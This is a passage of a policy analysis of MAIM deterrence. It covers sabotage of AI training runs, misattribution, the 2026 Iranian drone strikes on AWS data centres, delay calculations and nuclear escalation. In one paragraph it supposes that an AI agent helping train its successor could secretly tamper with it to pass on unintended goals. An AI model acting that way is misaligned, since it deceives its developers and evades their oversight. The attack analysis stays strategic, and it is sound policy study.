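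A private message, like the one Israel sent Syria's president in 2007, is probably the best compromise. It would be riskier after a cyber operation. Syria could not undo an air raid by learning who had carried it out, but a developer that learned of sabotage could search its systems, remove the intruder and restore a saved copy of the model. The victim could also publish the message.

Sometimes the victim works out a message for itself. In July 2026 hackers linked to Iran's government shut down a small British power plant for four days. British security officials called this a "warning shot", according to *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a ‘warning shot’* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a report in The Times. The officials could see that the plant had stopped and believed they knew who was responsible. They took the attack as a message about what Iran could do to more important targets,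 but they could not tell from it which British policy, if any, Iran wanted to change. A government that wanted a rival to stop one kind of training would have to be much more specific.

### Blaming the wrong state

The culprit might not be a state. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, but they also list disgruntled or ideologically motivated employees, senior executives, terrorists and AI agents. An AI agent that helps train its successor could tamper with it to pass on goals its developers never intended. If the developers then found convincing evidence of deliberate damage, they might suspect China instead of their own model.

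A third country that feared both American and Chinese AI could also sabotage an American run and frame China to provoke the United States. It would gain from the delay and perhaps from the quarrel that followed. Israeli intelligence wanted to blame Iran in 1981, which suggests that governments find this kind of deception tempting. MAIM could make it easier. If China had openly threatened to sabotage American projects, many people in Washington would need little further evidence to blame it.

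Banerjee and Aarne note that fear of being caught restrains states from attacking American companies. If sabotage of a training run is hard to trace, that restraint weakens. The victim may also be under pressure to decide quickly how to respond. A government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence might feel that it had only weeks, whereas Symantec did not publish its analysis of the early version of Stuxnet until 2013, more than five years after that version went into use.

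## Would destroying a data centre set a rival back, and at what risk?

Bombing a data centre, unlike covert sabotage, would be obvious as an attack. It would destroy scarce equipment and stop any work running on the chips. Iraq had only one reactor that mattered in 1981, but a leading AI developer has many sites and can move its work between them.

### What an attack destroys

| Part of the project | After an attack on one site |
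|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Lost or damaged; the owner has to find new ones |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Lost or damaged for months, perhaps longer |
| Unfinished run | Stops, then resumes from the last copy saved elsewhere |
| Weights and code | Survive if another site has a copy |
| Staff | Mostly survive, since many work elsewhere |
| Other sites | Unharmed |

An attacker may not need to hit the chips to shut down a data centre. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that destroying some of the cooling units can take the whole site offline (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Cooling units, generators and gas turbines usually stand in the open. If the attacker destroys only this equipment, the owner could probably reopen the site much sooner than if it also had to replace the chips.

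How much of an unfinished training run survives an attack depends on where the developer keeps saved copies of the model. A developer that sends a copy to another site every night loses at most a day's work. If all the copies are in the destroyed building, it loses all its progress on the run.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

In March 2026 Iran showed that drones can damage data centres. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign, Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported a "localized power issue" in the United Arab Emirates. Hours later, AWS (2026) added in its public status log that objects had struck a data centre, causing sparks and a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power.

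AWS divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Within a day a second zone had lost power too, and the main storage service, which AWS had designed to survive the loss of a single zone, began to fail. On 2 March the company said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed close to one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting had caused more damage.

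AWS first estimated that recovery would take hours, then at least a day, and by 30 April several months. On 15 September it announced it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, the log still listed the UAE operation as disrupted.

The damage in Bahrain was worse. Iran hit Amazon there again later in March, and the last reported strike of the spring came in early April, according to *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and was more than Amazon's backup arrangements could withstand. By September the whole Bahrain operation was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers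 Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so money was probably not the main obstacle to repairs. Tom's Hardware mentions a shortage of chips and the danger of starting repairs when the war might resume. A data centre in a country at peace might therefore recover faster.

The strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, but AWS says most customers resumed operations elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. A frontier training run is much harder to move than a bank's software because it needs tens of thousands of spare chips with fast connections between them.

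Iran's Fars news agency cited the Bahrain site's support for enemy military and intelligence work as the reason for the attack. Iran did not say that it wanted to stop anyone from training a model. Kahn reports that the American military ran some of its work on AWS, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected that work.

In July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, this time in reprisal for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). Amazon had moved its customers out of the site long before.

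These attacks were acts of war against infrastructure by a country that was already being bombed and had less to lose from escalation than a country at peace. They are good evidence of how long a damaged data centre can stay shut, but poor evidence of how a government would respond if a rival bombed its leading AI project in peacetime.

### Losing one site in ten

Suppose that a developer has ten equal sites and needs all of them for a 90-day run. If it loses one at the start, it still has 90 percent of its compute, so the run takes

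90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 days.

Suppose an attack slows a 90-day training run by a tenth. If it comes at the start, the run finishes ten days late. If it comes halfway through, the remaining 45 days of work take 50, so the run finishes five days late, plus the time needed to redo any work the developer had not saved.

The delay is longer if the destroyed site held more of the developer's chips. It also depends on how soon the developer can replace them. If f is the share of compute lost, W the work remaining (in days at full capacity) and R the number of days until replacement, then

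delay = W × f ÷ (1 − f) if the run ends before the replacement is ready

delay = f × R if the replacement is ready first.

The second formula also gives the time lost by a developer that does training runs back to back. Amazon's experience suggests that a year is a reasonable low estimate of the replacement time. Two years is a reasonable high estimate, because Epoch AI finds that even the largest data centres take less than that to go from empty land to operation.

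| Share of compute lost | Delay to one 90-day run | Work lost if replacement takes one year | Work lost if replacement takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 days | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 percent | 90 days | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90 percent | 11 to 22 months | 11 months | 22 months |

These figures assume that any of the developer's sites can take over work from any other. This assumption favours the defender, because the sites may have different chips or slow connections. If the developer's biggest site were destroyed, a run that fits only there would have to wait for a replacement site.

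The table also assumes that the developer builds nothing except the replacement, which favours the attacker. Suppose instead that the developer never replaces the lost sites but was already doubling its capacity every year, and that construction elsewhere continues on schedule. It had planned to reach four times today's capacity in two years. Losing 10 percent of today's capacity would delay that by about 13 days, and losing 90 percent by only three and a half months. The delays are short because most of the planned capacity had not been built when the attack happened.

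### Could the United States and China deny each other AI?

A model published on an internet forum is meant to do the same calculation for whole countries. Its author took advice from people on both sides of the MAIM debate, including Delaney, a critic, and Khoja, a supporter.

The model sets targets for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. One target corresponds to a superhuman AI researcher and a higher one to superintelligence. The author forecasts how much computing power each country will have, simulates destroying part of it, and measures how much later the country would reach each target. China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute in the underlying estimates, but the author lowers this to 9 percent by the time of an attack, assuming the United States will have blocked some of China's access to chips.

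The results depend heavily on what the attacker hits:

- **Existing data centres.** Destroying 50 to 90 percent of present compute has little effect on the timetable, because each year brings more new capacity than the last.
- **Chip factories.** There are few enough advanced factories and packaging plants to count on two hands, and losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. The longest delay is nearly ten times as great as from hitting data centres.
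- **Both together.** The longest delay is not much greater, but the attack stays effective for longer.
- **Repeated strikes.** If the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of new capacity every month, the delay is much longer. This amounts to a continuous war.

Overall, the author suggests that physical attacks would delay a rival by roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

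Attacks on chip factories face the dilemma that Yadlin described for reactors. They work best early, before anyone has seen a dangerous model, because the rival has installed most of the chips it needs by the time there is good evidence of danger.

A government can also recover much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips. The model assumes that the state gives its leading developer 90 percent of them, all for AI research. This nearly cancels the modelled delay when the attacker hits both data centres and chip factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

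Suppose, for example, that the leading developer has 20 percent of its country's compute (an invented figure). An attacker destroys half of the national total, spread evenly, and the government gives the developer 90 percent of what remains. The developer now has 45 percent of the original total, more than twice what it started with. To leave it worse off than before, the attacker would have to destroy more than about 78 percent of the country's compute (1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.90). In practice, moving the work onto other companies' chips would take time.

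A developer could also make up for lost compute by serving its customers less. The model's starting assumption is that the leading developer uses 37 percent of its compute to serve them. If so, a developer that lost one site in ten could keep its training on schedule by cutting that share of its compute by about 27 percent, though it would lose revenue.

The model probably understates the delay. It assumes that the victim keeps building as planned, although the author expects investors and insurers to be wary of paying for buildings that a foreign power might bomb, so the government would have to make up the difference. It also leaves out attacks on anything except compute and its supply chain, such as killing researchers. The forecasts also rely on AI speeding up its own development, which shortens the delays and is very uncertain. The exact number of years deserves little confidence, but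 the main result is more robust. One round of bombing is unlikely to stop a determined rival, because it can replace the computing power it loses.

### Whether the delay would be useful

A delay helps the attacker only if it can use the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, finds that growing compute shortens the period in which a state can still respond after discovering a violation. One variation assumes that the leading state wins decisively after 12 months of full-speed progress. On that assumption, a delay of ten days would hardly matter, but a year or two could give the attacker time to catch up or negotiate.

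Even a long delay may be less useful than it looks. According to the paper that sets out the denial model, a government that had been bombed would have less reason to treat the attacker generously if it later won the AI race. An attack meant to gain time for making AI safe might instead push the rival into building systems to defeat the attacker.

### The response of a nuclear power

Begin had some reason to expect that Iraq, which was fighting Iran and had no easy way to reach Israel, would not hit back hard. The United States and China could each respond to an attack on a data centre in many ways, such as bombing one in return, destroying satellites or attacking military bases, and both have nuclear weapons.

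The attacks that might be easiest to keep limited are also the least useful. By the calculation above, destroying one site in ten delays a run by days. Under the denial model, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets to gain years, and some of those targets might need separate strikes on several halls or power connections. A government that saw dozens of explosions on its territory could easily conclude that a general war had begun.

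The two countries are also unequally exposed to attack. According to the denial model, a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy more targets with armed forces that are less able to reach them. China might also lose much of its chip supply, since its developers depend partly on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. MAIM requires both sides to be able to threaten sabotage, but the American threat of a physical attack may be far more credible than the Chinese one.

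Taiwan makes attacks on the supply chain especially dangerous. Beijing claims the island, and the United States might defend it. A strike on TSMC's factories would hit a third party and could draw both powers into a war they already fear. It could also damage the attacker's own AI industry and much of the world's electronics production.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to think that neither country would start such a war. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power to prevent activity that looks harmless.

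They don't think this rules war out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over a threat to its position, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The crisis shows that nuclear weapons do not always make leaders avoid a confrontation, but it is an imperfect comparison. American leaders had photographs of missile sites on an island near Florida, and they used a naval blockade and a private deal instead of bombing.

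### Misjudged warnings

Leaders might also misjudge how a confrontation would go. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count planes or missiles, so each government may believe it would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

Physical attacks would add another kind of error, because early-warning radar can track a missile but cannot detect whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear. A government that launched conventional missiles at data centres would be relying on its rival to wait until they landed before responding.

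Clear warnings might reduce these dangers, but the United States has not published a policy on how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national deterrence strategy covering the theft of model weights and attacks on AI infrastructure, and describes its absence as a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a shorter public statement that is deliberately vague in places. The responses it mentions include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

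A government that does not want to commit itself to war over one data centre has reason to be somewhat vague about how it would respond to an attack. But a rival could then underestimate the response and attack. MAIM makes this worse, because each government would have to judge both which AI projects its rival would attack and how its rival would respond if attacked.

### Restraint or concealment

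Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make governments hold back. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this argument. They think mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides. But they doubt deterrence could halt AI permanently, because some progress does not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places.

Restraint is most plausible before any attack, when a government can still protect its data centres by slowing down. Once bombs have destroyed them, it has already suffered much of the damage it risked by racing, and it knows that its rival is willing to attack. It might still give in to avoid further strikes. The nuclear cases differ, since Syria never rebuilt its reactor but Iraq moved its work into a covert programme.

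Hiding a frontier project would be harder than hiding centrifuges, but it would be possible on a smaller scale. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with a capacity of up to 100,000 H100s. A government whose data centre had been bombed would have a strong reason to use such sites and to spread a run over several. That would probably slow its work, which a supporter of MAIM could count as a success, but the attacker would also know less about its rival's progress.

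A government could put its chips underground, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow, but the equipment the chips rely on would be harder to protect. Nearly all the power a training run uses turns into heat, which the site has to release outside. An attacker could still hit the cooling equipment or power lines there. The chips would survive, however, so the owner might need only months to recover, and the attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

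After Iran's strikes, Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told the Guardian that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. Such defences would make small attacks less likely to succeed, but would also encourage an attacker to fire more missiles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. The milder steps in MAIM's plan for gradual escalation would no longer work, so a government that wanted to stop a rival would have to choose between risking nuclear war and doing nothing.

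A state takeover of AI projects is probably the most likely response to a large attack, because it would restore computing power quickly and give officials control of security. It would also put research under military or intelligence agencies, which might let in fewer outside evaluators and publish less about their models. The programme would be much easier to attribute to the state, since the state would now be running it. In a war, the new data centres would more clearly be lawful targets, but bombing them would be a direct attack on the armed forces of a nuclear power.
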